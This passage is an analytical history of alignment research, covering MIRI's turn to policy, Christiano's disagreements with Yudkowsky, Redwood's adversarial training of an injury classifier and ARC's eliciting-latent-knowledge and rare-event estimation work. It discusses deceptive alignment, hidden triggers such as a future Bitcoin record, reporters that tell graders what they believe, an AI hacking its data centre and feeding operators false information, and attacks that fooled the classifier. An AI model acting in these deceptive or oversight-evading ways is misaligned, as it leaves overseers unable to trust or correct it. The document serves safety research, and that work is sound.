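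The post appeared on April Fools' Day, but its pessimism was sincere. According to a MIRI staff member, whose explanation Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, the joke was limited to the title and one answer near the end. The date led some readers to dismiss the post and others to think, wrongly, that MIRI had adopted a policy of giving up.

Two months later, Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons to expect disaster. He argued that people must get alignment right on the first try with a sufficiently powerful system, because failure would leave nobody able to try again. He also thought that some of the worst problems would not show up in weaker systems.

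By 2022, Yudkowsky and Soares had stopped focusing on alignment research themselves. A colleague explained that the two thought MIRI's projects were producing results too slowly to matter before AGI arrived, not that the projects had produced nothing.

MIRI turned this into a formal change of priorities in its January 2024 strategy update, which put policy and communications ahead of research. It had become less hopeful about a technical solution, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some staff had expected. It had also become more hopeful about political action, because the public and policymakers had been more receptive than it expected to arguments about extinction from AI. MIRI was pleasantly surprised by the response to a magazine article in which Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and Senator Chuck Schumer had opened a forum on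 AI by asking attendees how likely they thought AI was to lead to a doomsday scenario. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but considered everything else even less promising.

One staff member dissented in the notes to the update. They agreed MIRI could help with policy in the short term, but thought research was its greater strength over the medium and long term. They wanted MIRI to do more technical work in support of regulation, such as developing safety standards, and suggested drawing on its experience in agent foundations. They also expected more from persuading AI companies and academics than from seeking major regulation within one to three years.

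### The end of the agent foundations team

In its January 2024 update, MIRI had promised to continue its alignment research and expand the research team. Five months later, it announced that it was parting ways with the Agent Foundations team. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about this type of work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Senior staff had considered and rejected both giving the team a new focus and letting it become an independent group that MIRI would host but not fund from its general budget.

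This is the closest MIRI came to a verdict on agent foundations, and it again concerns time. MIRI praised the team's work and did not claim to have found a flaw in it. The institute was not short of money either. At the end of 2024, it had just over two years of reserves, more than it usually had when it asked for donations, and it cancelled plans for its first formal fundraiser since 2019.

A reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) pointed out a tension in the decision. MIRI was campaigning for a halt to frontier AI development. A halt is meant to gain time, so if MIRI succeeded, slow theoretical research would become more valuable, and whoever took it up would benefit from as much earlier work as possible. MIRI could reply that it had to choose where its own effort would do most good, and that the researchers were free to continue elsewhere, though they could do so only if someone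 else paid them.

Demski wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. In August 2024 he had been out of work for over a month, had not yet secured funding and had set up a page where supporters could pay him directly. He planned to continue much the same research, and several people inside and outside MIRI had encouraged him to.

Demski's main programme is to work out when an agent that can modify itself will preserve its safety-relevant properties. The agent must be able to trust a successor that may be more intelligent, and whose actions it therefore can't predict in detail. Soares had reported solving the original version of this problem in 2018, but Demski was working on a broader one. AI tools could help him prove results about it, but would probably help less with deciding what "trust" should mean here.

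### Christiano's reply

The best-known reply to MIRI's pessimism about the field came from Paul Christiano, who had founded ARC in 2021. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) lists 19 points of agreement with "AGI Ruin" and 27 of disagreement. Christiano agreed that AI systems might deliberately and permanently take power from humanity, that this could happen soon, and that no existing plan was likely to work without a lot of revision. He objected mainly to Yudkowsky's confidence.

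Christiano also objected that Yudkowsky's confidence that alignment is hard came largely from his own experience of working on it. Society had put very little effort into the problem, and Christiano doubted that MIRI could make significant progress on most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. If MIRI would probably have failed whether or not alignment was hard, its failure is little evidence of the difficulty. For example, MIRI had failed to find a coherent formula for corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from people, but Christiano considered this weak evidence that none exists. He added that the problem might still be very hard.

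I think this is right about the inference from MIRI's failures, though it doesn't dispose of MIRI's pessimism.

 

MIRI's leaders already doubted other groups' proposals before they gave up on the 2017 directions, and much of "AGI Ruin" is about how powerful AI systems would behave rather than the results of MIRI's projects.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed more deeply about trial and error. Christiano accepted that people may get only one chance to align the first system capable of taking over, but he argued that researchers can learn useful things before then by creating small-scale versions of alignment failures and testing remedies on them. He also expected AI systems to speed up alignment research well before they became catastrophically dangerous. He thought Yudkowsky too often moved from a flaw in one version of a proposal to pessimism about the whole approach. To show that an approach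 will fail, a critic has to consider the better versions that future researchers might find.

In *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, a theorist sympathized with the charge that Yudkowsky was overconfident and agreed that he had been badly wrong to predict that physicists would not find the Higgs boson. But the theorist thought uncertainty should make people more worried. If engineers overlook something in the design of a rocket, it is much more likely to explode than to use less fuel than expected. The theorist saw a good future with AI as a similarly narrow target, so whatever researchers have overlooked will probably hurt their chances.

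In his reply to the review, Yudkowsky said that solutions worked out on paper would also fail, which is why he wants people to enhance human intelligence first. He is therefore also pessimistic about the kind of research MIRI had pursued for most of a decade.

The rocket comparison also depends on the dispute about trial and error. Rocket engineers often overlook things, and they find many of their mistakes by testing engines on the ground. If weaker AI systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones, alignment researchers can test the weaker systems and find much of what they have overlooked while they can still fix it. If the worst failures appear only in systems that are too powerful to correct, those tests will miss them.

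## Redwood Research: the injury classifier

When Christiano published his reply to Yudkowsky in June 2022, Redwood Research had just finished the kind of experiment he had in mind, a small-scale model of a serious failure for testing a remedy. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) credit Christiano with the original proposal.

The experiment was about high-stakes settings, where a single failure could be catastrophic. Most experimental work on alignment had tried to improve a model's average behaviour, which isn't enough in these settings. An AI system that runs a company's computers might do good work a million times and then hand control to an attacker once. Ordinary training may never correct such a failure, because the situation that triggers it may never come up during training.

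Redwood hoped that adversarial training would expose such failures in advance. Ziegler and colleagues assumed that people can recognise a catastrophe when they see one but can't check every output. A developer might pay people to look closely at tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not at the hundreds of millions a model could produce once in use.

Redwood used fiction to study this safely. Its system read three sentences of a story and had to write a fourth in which no character suffered a new physical injury. Such an injury stood in for the catastrophe. Contractors could spot injuries without special expertise, and the task was simple enough for fairly small models. But no program could check the answers automatically, and the same is probably true of many real catastrophes.

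### How the system worked

The system consisted of two models. The generator, a language model that Redwood had trained further on stories from a fan fiction website, wrote the new sentence. The classifier, a smaller model with 304 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), read all four sentences and scored from 0 to 1 how likely the new one was to introduce an injury. If the score was above a chosen threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the generator tried again, up to 100 times. The system failed whenever the classifier accepted a sentence that introduced an injury.

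Redwood trained the classifier in four steps:

1. Contractors labelled about 166,000 story excerpts, roughly 10% of which contained a new injury. Redwood trained a baseline classifier on these.
2. Contractors wrote injuries by hand that they hoped the classifier would miss. This produced 1,492 new training examples.
3. GPT-3, a much larger language model, paraphrased the handwritten examples. Redwood kept the paraphrases that got past the classifier and had contractors label them, which added 12,514 examples.
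4. Contractors produced another 4,904 examples with a rewriting tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements.

After each round of attacks, Redwood trained a new classifier on all the kinds of data it had so far. Each adversarial excerpt it added replaced an ordinary one, so all four classifiers were trained on the same number of examples. Any difference between them should come from the type of data rather than the amount.

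Redwood then had to decide how cautious to make the filter. A lower threshold blocks more injuries but also more harmless sentences. Contractors compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, and the team chose the lowest threshold that barely affected quality. With the final classifier, the system rejected any sentence that scored above 0.0018. It wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but raters still preferred the filtered version 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

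This caution may do unusually little harm to the quality of fiction, because a story can continue in many ways and the generator can usually find another good sentence. Ziegler and colleagues did not expect every important task to allow so many good alternatives.

### Random failures and deliberate attacks

The team tested the classifiers on 100,033 new excerpts, of which 2,447 contained an injury. They also measured the average time contractors needed to find an example that fooled the classifier. The table compares the baseline with the final classifier, using figures from the latest version of the paper. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

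| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in the random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Estimated failure rate of the filtered system | 0.0030% (0–0.0070%) | 0.0022% (0–0.0056%) |
| Minutes per adversarial example, without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| Minutes per adversarial example, with the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

The failure rate is the share of the system's final outputs that contain an injury. Counting the misses among accepted sentences in the random test would give a slightly wrong answer. Suppose only one in ten continuations of a battle scene gets past the classifier. The scene will then supply few accepted sentences to the test, but in real use the system would keep trying until it had one. The team corrected for this by giving more weight to difficult openings:

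failure rate = Σ w(x)·c / Σ w(x), with w(x) = 1 / a(x)

The sums run over the accepted sentences. Here c is 1 if the sentence contains an injury and 0 if it doesn't, and a(x) is the share of continuations of the opening x that the classifier accepts. A sentence from the battle scene gets a weight of 10.

The filter reduced injuries in ordinary stories from about 2.4% of sentences to about 0.003%. But the baseline classifier achieved this before any adversarial training, and the further fall to 0.0022% afterward is far too small to distinguish from chance. Even at the lower rate, 100 million sentences would contain about 2,200 injuries, whereas Redwood was aiming for none that it could find.

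The test couldn't have detected a moderate improvement. Redwood would have needed roughly 1.6 million labelled outputs from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the failure rate. It had estimated that 30,000 labels cost about $10,000, so that many would have cost more than $500,000 per classifier. The result is consistent with adversarial training having had no effect on random failures, and also with a useful reduction.

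Most of the misses were mild. In one of the two sentences that got past the final classifier, a character tells another that he didn't look so good last time, which might mean he was hurt or drunk. The researchers considered only one miss in the whole random test clearly injurious, a passing mention of a character who had died. The final classifier caught it and the other three did not, but one example isn't enough to show that adversarial training helped.

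The results against deliberate attacks were better. Adversarial training about doubled the time contractors needed to find an example that fooled the classifier, both with and without the tool. The final classifier also resisted most of the examples that had fooled earlier versions, and the examples that did fool it usually fooled those versions too. Training therefore seems to have fixed some weaknesses without introducing many new ones.

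The remaining failures also became less severe, although the evidence for this is weak. For the conference version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues had one researcher rate the severity of ten successful attacks on each classifier, without knowing which classifier each attack had fooled. The worst attack on the baseline involved a character losing his only hand, while the worst on the final classifier hinted that someone's father had died.

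A labelling mistake makes the times harder to interpret. Because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the labels, contractors judging the test examples could not answer "Unsure", so many borderline cases counted as injuries. The 26 minutes is how long it took to find something that most labellers would call an injury if they had to choose. Finding a clear injury could take much longer.

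The reported speed-up from the tool also differs greatly between versions of the paper. In an early draft, the team described an informal trial with a single contractor, who found an adversarial example every 20 minutes with the tool but only one in three and a half hours without it, suggesting a tenfold speed-up. In the larger experiment in the latest version, the speed-up was about 1.5 times against the baseline and 1.7 times against the final classifier. The later figures are more reliable, but both experiments mostly measured borderline attacks. Redwood guessed that the tool helps much more with serious injuries.

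The accounts also differ on whether Redwood tried to automate the search. In its May 2022 announcement, the team said it had not bothered to train a model to find the classifier's mistakes. It reasoned that if such a model could reliably write injuries that the classifier missed, a classifier built from the same starting model should be able to learn to recognise them. In the conference paper, however, the team reported that it had tried to train such a model and failed. Its examples lacked variety, and many were harmless sentences that a classifier had wrongly rejected.

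### From May to September 2022

In its May announcement, Redwood said the trained classifiers were significantly harder to break. It described the work as progress towards techniques that might make deceptive alignment substantially less likely. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well only until it has a chance to pursue other goals.

Redwood had already reported the results that later looked disappointing: the attack time with the tool had risen only from 13 to 26 minutes, and adversarial training had not improved performance on random examples. But readers could easily misunderstand the results. One reader congratulated the team on reducing failures by three orders of magnitude, but that reduction came from the filter and its strict threshold and had little or nothing to do with adversarial training.

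Another reader, who had hoped for a method that made attacks many orders of magnitude harder, asked whether the project had worked at all. The reader added that the first doubling in difficulty is probably the easiest to achieve. A Redwood researcher replied that they had also hoped for more, but still considered the classifier quite robust by the standards of the field. They guessed that a person without the tool would need at least several hours to find a clear failure.

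By September, Redwood Research had run some quick follow-up tests. One was to check whether the classifier had learned from the roughly 6,000 adversarial examples in its training data. It mostly had not. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, the classifier treated more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites it had not trained on as safe, even though labellers had marked 79% of those in the training set as injurious. (The paper gives 62%. The higher figure may include the examples marked "Unsure", which Redwood treated as injuries during training.)

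Contractors needed twice as long to attack the classifier, probably because training raised the scores of many adversarial examples just enough to cross the very strict threshold of 0.0018. But the scores stayed so low that the classifier can hardly be said to have learned what the examples had in common.

A member of the team also used the tool to construct an example with an unambiguous injury, in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly after snapping out a list of security measures. The classifier gave this a 0.10% probability of being injurious, below the threshold of 0.18%, so the filter would have let it through. The example took about 40 minutes to find. The paper contains a similar one, in which a character's heart explodes, that took a researcher about an hour.

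The generator would almost never write such a sentence by itself. Redwood allowed it because a dangerous model might act very differently in a rare situation its developers hadn't foreseen, and a safeguard would need to work there too. By that standard, it was a serious failure for the classifier to miss a death this obvious.

One reader gave the same passage to GPT-3, which missed the injury when asked directly but found it when asked to go through the text sentence by sentence. Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, since the passage had been tailored to a particular classifier. Comparing the two models would require attacking GPT-3 with the same tool and measuring how long it took.

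### Redwood's diagnosis

Redwood offered several explanations, which it described as informed speculation. One was that contractors had mostly supplied borderline examples. They were told to get the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, and the easiest way was to make the injury vague. In a typical example, a character casually mentions having tried something that looked easy, and only the earlier sentences reveal that she means slitting someone's throat. Training on such examples gave the classifier little chance to learn to recognize injuries such as exploding eyes. Redwood thought it should have rewarded contractors for making injuries more severe.

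Redwood had also retrained the classifier too rarely. It updated the model only once during the work with the rewriting tool, so contractors could keep reusing a trick that worked. With many small rounds of retraining, the classifier might have learned each trick quickly, forcing contractors to look for new ones.

Too few rounds could also have made the classifier look more robust than it was. Text that people have repeatedly edited to fool a classifier tends to read oddly. The classifier may have just learned to flag odd text, which would slow down this type of attack without making it better at detecting injuries in normal prose. Redwood suspected that this explained much of the measured improvement. But training on the handwritten and paraphrased examples alone had already made attacks with the tool slower, so at least some of the benefit carried over from one type of attack to another.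 The team had no good way to measure robustness against attacks in general.

The models were also small. About 6,000 examples is not many for learning all the ways a person can get hurt, and a larger model would probably have learned more from each. But Redwood thought it would learn little about alignment by using one.

The task mostly tested what the classifier could understand. One commenter cited a sentence about somebody's mitochondria being "liberated", which only a reader who knows some biology would recognise as fatal. A model could try hard to block injuries and still miss this one. Alignment researchers worry more about a model that understands what people want and does something else.

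The catastrophes that most concern Redwood take skill to cause. Its example was an AI system that hacks into the data centre where it runs and feeds its operators false information so that everything looks normal. A weak model couldn't do this by accident, and a capable one could avoid it simply by not trying. To make the injury task more like this, Redwood suggested counting only injuries that the new sentence describes vividly, and training the generator itself to avoid them. Weak models would then almost never fail, because they can't write a vivid injury, and any model that can write one should also be able to learn not to.

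These changes would make the experiment a better analogy, but also easier. Redwood expected a capable system to avoid catastrophes easily if it had "the right incentives", and one reader asked what those were. Providing those incentives is much of what makes alignment difficult.

Even with better contractors and bigger models, adversarial training would still need a specific input on which the model fails, and sometimes nobody can produce one. Redwood imagined a model that misbehaves only when it sees a genuine Bitcoin record long enough to show that the year is 2030. A researcher who knew about this trigger still couldn't forge the record, because that would take far too much computing power. Redwood hoped that "relaxed" adversarial training would help by letting the searcher describe the kind of situation in which a model would fail, instead of having to construct it, but the classifier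 project did not test this.

Redwood concluded that robustness in difficult settings doesn't come easily to a team that makes many mistakes. It did not think the results showed much about easier settings or better execution, so it denied having shown a negative result. The evidence supports this modest conclusion. The classifier had several known faults, and the team never repeated the experiment with them corrected, so nobody can say which faults mattered or whether the method would have worked without them. But for the same reason, the claim that poor execution caused the failure is unproven. When a reader asked why Redwood didn't just make the corrections, it replied that this would mean almost starting again, and that it could learn faster from simpler tasks.

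### Was the failure predictable?

In March 2023, a group of outside critics published a long review of Redwood, arguing that the result should have surprised nobody. Hundreds or thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend models against adversarial examples, mostly without success. On one standard image recognition test, the best models still got fewer than half of the images right after an attacker made barely visible changes. Redwood had chosen a harder version of the problem, in which the attacker could write anything. The critics thought a more thorough literature review and conversations with specialists could have saved considerable time and money.

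They linked this to a shortage of senior machine learning researchers at Redwood, which had received about $21 million. Roughly a third of that paid for a shared office, and the rest covered all of Redwood's research, so the figure doesn't show what the classifier cost.

A machine learning professor who had advised Redwood disagreed. He argued that almost any ambitious project that fails can be made to look doomed in hindsight, and said people had told him that several of his most successful projects wouldn't work. He thought Redwood had picked an interesting problem but carried out the work badly, mainly by taking too long to notice that its approach wasn't working.

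He also thought the team had tried to do two hard things at once by letting attackers write anything and using a definition of failure that only people could apply. Redwood cared mostly about the first and had chosen the second somewhat arbitrarily, so in his view it should have begun with the simplest task that allowed unrestricted attacks. The project did succeed by academic standards, since NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper. But the reviewers seemed to like the human definition of failure best, which Redwood cared about less.

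The critics accepted some of this. They said they didn't object to the choice of problem, but thought a team entering such a crowded field should bring a new idea. The professor's argument doesn't fully answer that, because a team can reasonably take on a problem with a long record of failure and still have good reason to find out why the earlier attempts failed.

How new the project was depends on what it is compared with. Another researcher thought that defences for image models were the wrong comparison, because other groups had already asked people to write text that fools language models and then trained on that text. He guessed that about 100 papers had done something similar before Redwood. He still considered the approach underexplored and was glad that Redwood had looked into it.

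Someone who had worked on the project replied that they could fool one of those earlier models by hand in about ten minutes, but had needed the rewriting tool to fool Redwood's. This is only weak evidence that Redwood's model was more robust, because the comparison was informal and the earlier model did a different job, judging whether text was positive or negative. Ziegler and colleagues similarly wrote in the paper that people could easily find mistakes without help in most earlier work, whereas Redwood's classifier became hard enough to fool that contractors needed better tools.

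Another defence was that Redwood had originally hoped to remove only "competent" failures, where the model had the knowledge to give the right answer. That could be feasible even if stopping every failure is impossible. But the person who made this argument admitted that the distinction had not stayed very clear in practice, which is consistent with Redwood's own complaint about the task.

### What became of adversarial training

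Redwood next chose simpler tasks, so its researchers no longer had to wait for contractors. They wanted to know whether a model must train on the worst failures or whether milder ones are enough, how often it needs updating, and whether simple forms of relaxed adversarial training work.

Redwood soon lost its enthusiasm for adversarial training. The professor, who also advised on this work, wrote that Redwood tried some simpler settings, made less progress than it wanted over several months, and stopped. By March 2023, the outside critics also understood that Redwood had largely dropped adversarial training.

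The new tasks avoided the slow labelling and the vague definition of injury, so those parts of Redwood's diagnosis can't explain why progress was still poor. But the tasks weren't a clean test of the method either. The professor thought that Redwood could have decided to stop after one or two months, and that part of the delay again came from not knowing the literature. The team once spent a few weeks stuck on what turned out to be a standard problem in another form. He believed that Redwood had since learned to take related work more seriously and would be much faster if it tried again.

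By then, much of Redwood's published research was on interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network produces its answers. One of its papers, which traced how a language model performs a particular task, impressed the outside critics, but they rated it no higher than the best work by independent researchers and students with far less money. Redwood told them it considered causal scrubbing more significant. This method tests whether a proposed explanation of a network's behaviour is correct. The critics agreed that it was more original and addressed an important problem, but weren't sure it would lead to a practical solution.

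Redwood had also expanded its interpretability work quickly, temporarily bringing in 30 to 50 junior people to apply its methods. The critics had heard that many of the junior people's projects failed for lack of supervision. They also reported that Redwood didn't intend to continue with interpretability beyond the following six months, which made them question whether the expansion had been worthwhile.

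Redwood's chief executive replied that he shared many of the reviewers' concerns, though he disagreed with parts of the review. He wasn't satisfied with how much research Redwood was producing, and blamed this largely on how it was organised and on weak management. If he was right, the same weaknesses may have affected both programmes, and Redwood's decision to leave them for other safety work is weaker evidence against the methods than it might seem.

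## ARC: from eliciting latent knowledge to heuristic explanations, 2021–2024

Christiano proposed Redwood's injury experiment, but his own group, ARC, worked on a different problem, which grew out of his earlier research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One idea was amplification, in which AI assistants split a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano came to doubt that this would uncover everything a system knows. *My research methodology* considers a system that plans with a physical model too complicated for anyone to understand. The system might choose a plan in which computers out of view hack the cameras and show people a convincing fiction, and amplification would give people no way to find out. He hoped to solve this problem with imitative generalization, which he had worked on at OpenAI. It searches for changes to a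 person's picture of the world that would improve the person's predictions.

But the best picture of the world for making predictions might leave out familiar things such as diamonds and people. Someone who adopted it could predict what a camera will show without being able to say what is in the room. This problem led Christiano to ELK.

Neither older idea was a finished method when he moved on. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes imitative generalisation as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". When a forum user asked, *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that’s being pursued?*, the reply was that amplification remained plausible but was "still not really fleshed out".

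### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault that protects a diamond to explain the problem. An AI system controls the vault's defences. For every plan the system considers, a model predicts what the vault's camera will show, and the system carries out a plan whose predicted video people would approve.

Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. A plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look perfect. But the model could hardly predict that video correctly unless it had inferred that the diamond would be gone. ELK is the problem of extracting this knowledge from the model.

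The obvious approach is to add a "reporter", a component that reads the model's internal workings and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Developers would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. The trouble is that two very different reporters would pass this training:

| Reporter | Simple cases used in training | Diamond swapped for a perfect fake |
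|---|---|---|
| Reports what the model knows | Correct | "No, the diamond is gone" |
| Predicts what a person would believe | Correct | "Yes, the diamond is there" |

Both reporters get the same score, so nothing in the training data favours the honest one. If the people labelling the data make a mistake, the dishonest reporter scores higher because it repeats the mistake.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives a more familiar example. A language model might complete a sentence about breaking a mirror with "seven years of bad luck", even though it would call this a superstition if asked directly. Training it on corrected answers may teach it to tell the truth, or only to give answers that its graders think are true.

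Christiano and his colleagues looked for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible, though not necessarily likely, situation in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. ARC set this standard because it feared that a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon after AI passes that level, leaving too little time to find another.

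The game lets researchers reject an idea in an afternoon instead of spending months building it. But on its undated theory page, the Alignment Research Center acknowledged that the game may rule out methods that would work because of some helpful structure in real models. A proposal that loses therefore can't, in principle, be guaranteed to work in every case, but it might still work on the systems people actually build.

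### A fix and its counterexample

One proposal was to have people deliberately create cases that would fool other people. The game went roughly as follows.

1. A trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool a colleague, who sees only the video and the list of actions. The operator then labels what really happened.
2. Suppose there are 100 flaws in the camera's software that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and uses flaw 9 to fake the picture. The colleague thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe.
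3. The operator labels the case "stolen". A reporter that predicts the colleague's belief answers "safe" and loses points, while an honest reporter answers "stolen". So far, the fix works.
4. But training might instead produce a reporter that predicts what a much more thorough person would believe, someone who checks for all 100 flaws. This reporter also answers "stolen". It does as well as the honest one on every case the operator can create.
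5. Later, the vault's AI uses an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that no person knows. Even the thorough person would see nothing wrong, so the reporter answers "safe".

The builder can respond by having AI assistants teach people more science so that people can set harder traps. The breaker answers that training a neural network may be a more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than anything resembling science. If so, the vault's AI would still know things that people had not learned.

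Other proposals tried to penalise dishonest reporters more than honest ones. An honest reporter needs something like a dictionary that translates the model's concepts into human ones, while a dishonest reporter needs a model of how a person thinks. The latter seems much larger, so developers could penalise reporters for their size. But the dictionary may have to grow with the model. If the model represents the vault atom by atom, even the word "diamond" could need a long entry, while the description of how a person thinks stays the same size. Eventually the penalty would favour the dishonest reporter.

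Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising the time a reporter takes to answer, since an honest reporter can reuse work the model has already done. They found a counterexample to this too, but thought a cleverly designed set of training questions might overcome it. They also noted that it seemed necessary to use information beyond the reporter's answers. Friedl later proved, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), that no training based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee honesty.

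None of the proposals in the report worked in the worst case, but ARC did not consider itself stuck. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. ARC was optimistic that by the end of 2022 it would have made significant progress towards either solving the problem or understanding why it is hard.

### The prize

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited anyone to propose a strategy for ELK, with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reported that the first round drew 30 proposals from 25 people, and eight of them shared $70,000. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

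ARC awarded prizes for promising ideas, and nobody received the $50,000 maximum. ARC had said it would publish summaries of the proposals and counterexamples to them, so a proposal could win even if ARC already had a counterexample to it. The contest is some evidence that ARC had not overlooked an easy solution to ELK. It is not strong evidence that the problem is unsolvable, because entrants had only about two months after the report came out to understand the problem and propose something.

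### From answers to explanations

The honest and dishonest reporters give the same answers in training, but for different reasons. The ELK report had suggested trying to tell them apart by those reasons. ARC now began to study what it means to explain why a computation gives a particular result, and by November 2022 ARC described this work as central to its approach to ELK.

A proof is the strictest kind of explanation, but proving anything useful about a large neural network is probably hopeless. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, therefore looked for a looser kind of argument. They began with a rule of thumb that mathematicians already use. If you know how likely two events are, but have no reason to think they are related, treat them as independent:

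P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

For example, the rule can be used to estimate how many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, lie between 10,000 and 10,100. A number of that size has about a 1 in 9.2 chance of being prime, so the rule gives each possible pair a 1 in 85 chance. The estimate is therefore about 1.2 pairs in the range, but there are actually four.

Some of the error is luck, and some comes from connections that the rule ignores. If a large number is prime, it is odd, so the number two above it is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime. This and other known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. A correction can also overturn an estimate completely. The rule alone predicts just as many pairs of primes that differ by one. But one number in each of those pairs is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

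The same thing happens in circuits, which are closer to neural networks. Suppose two parts of a circuit each output 1 with probability 3/8, and the circuit as a whole outputs 1 if exactly one of them does. Presuming independence gives

2 × 3/8 × 5/8 ≈ 0.47

In the paper's example, however, the two parts share an input and usually agree, so the true probability is 0.25. Noticing the shared input is a reason to revise the estimate, even without checking every possible input.

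ARC wanted to turn this practice into a program, which it called a heuristic estimator. The program would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, it would always give an answer and would revise it as people supplied better arguments. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties it should have. For instance, irrelevant arguments should not change its guess, and a proof that a quantity can't be negative should rule out negative guesses. They knew of no program with all six properties, and their own best attempt often produced probabilities below 0 or above 1.

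Valid arguments can also make an estimate worse. If three unknown numbers are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that one of them is +1 raises the guess to 1, but if the other two are −1, the sum is −1 and the proof has moved the guess in the wrong direction. A person who chose which proofs to supply could therefore mislead the program without making a false claim. This matters for safety because ARC hoped to find explanations by automatic search, and a poorly designed search could select misleading ones.

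The paper's best support for the idea comes from number theory. It offers a guess that a convincing heuristic argument could be found for more than 75% of the open problems in Wikipedia's number theory category, but warns readers not to take the figure too seriously. Whether trained neural networks have such explanations is a separate, harder question.

### Two uses for an explanation

ARC published its first accounts of mechanistic anomaly detection in late 2022. In ordinary cases, the vault's model predicts a picture of a diamond because a diamond is in front of a working camera. ARC would look for an explanation of the model's predictions in these trusted cases. If a thief then taped a photograph of the diamond over the lens, the model would still predict a picture of a diamond, but the old explanation would no longer account for the prediction, so the system would raise an alarm.

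The system doesn't have to work out what the thief did. The ELK report had not required much more, although its aim was to get a model to report what it knows. A solution only had to distinguish the normal reason for a reassuring video from all the others, even if the model could attribute the others only to chance. A harmless change, such as a new lens, might also look unusual, so the method would need a good account of what is normal.

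Low probability estimation, which ARC set out in 2024, addresses the rare but disastrous failures that Redwood had tried to remove with adversarial training. Some of these failures may have triggers that no search can find, such as the unforgeable Bitcoin record in Redwood's example.

ARC hoped to estimate how often such a failure occurs without needing an example of one. SHA-256, a function that scrambles data for security, shows why this might be possible. Nobody can feasibly find an input that makes it output 256 zeros. But its outputs look random, so it is easy to estimate that a random input has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of doing so. If developers could similarly estimate a model's chance of behaving catastrophically, they could train the model to lower that chance.

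### The 2024 experiment

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested a simple version of this. They used three small language models (with one, two and four layers) and eight kinds of random input, including strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and Spanish text. For each combination of model and input type, they chose 256 target tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model rarely predicted as the next one.

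To measure how rare the targets were, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. The chosen targets had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. At the bottom of that range, the "true" figure is rough because it comes from only about four occurrences. Each method then had to estimate the probabilities using only 65,536 runs of the model, usually too few for random sampling to produce the target even once.

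For each input in a sample of random inputs, the method inspired by heuristic explanations records the 512 numbers from which the model calculates its final scores. It splits each record into two parts, chosen to be uncorrelated across the sample. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 records, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, some of which may produce an output that never occurred in the sample.

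The rival methods search for inputs that trigger the target. They sample promising inputs more often, then correct for the oversampling. If the search samples an input 1,000 times as often as it should, each success on that input counts as a thousandth of a success.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by how far it was from the truth in proportion. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the penalty is

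r − ln r − 1

A perfect estimate has r = 1 and a penalty of 0. An estimate ten times too high has a penalty of about 1.4, while one ten times too low has a penalty of about 6.7. The larger penalty for low estimates suits a safety test, where underestimating a danger is usually the worse mistake.

Both search methods beat the independence method on average. The independence method beat naive sampling, which Wu and Hilton represented by the best single guess for all targets. The ranking was the same under a second way of scoring.

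This is a poor result for the independence method, but only weak evidence against heuristic explanations in general. The method applies the presumption of independence only at the model's last step and does not explain the earlier steps. The targets also suited the rival methods, because inputs that trigger those targets could be found. But the experiment gives no example of a neural network on which the independence method outperforms its rivals. The case for it still depends on functions like SHA-256 and on the hope of better methods. Wu and Hilton remained interested because training a model to lower a search-based estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, whereas using an explanation-based estimate could offer something new.

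The test was also very different from the failures that worry ARC. It covered single tokens, which a developer could filter out, and each input token was chosen independently. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) later reported weaknesses in both methods. For the rarest targets, search often finds nothing and returns an estimate of zero, while the independence method tends to overestimate their probability because uncorrelated parts need not be independent.

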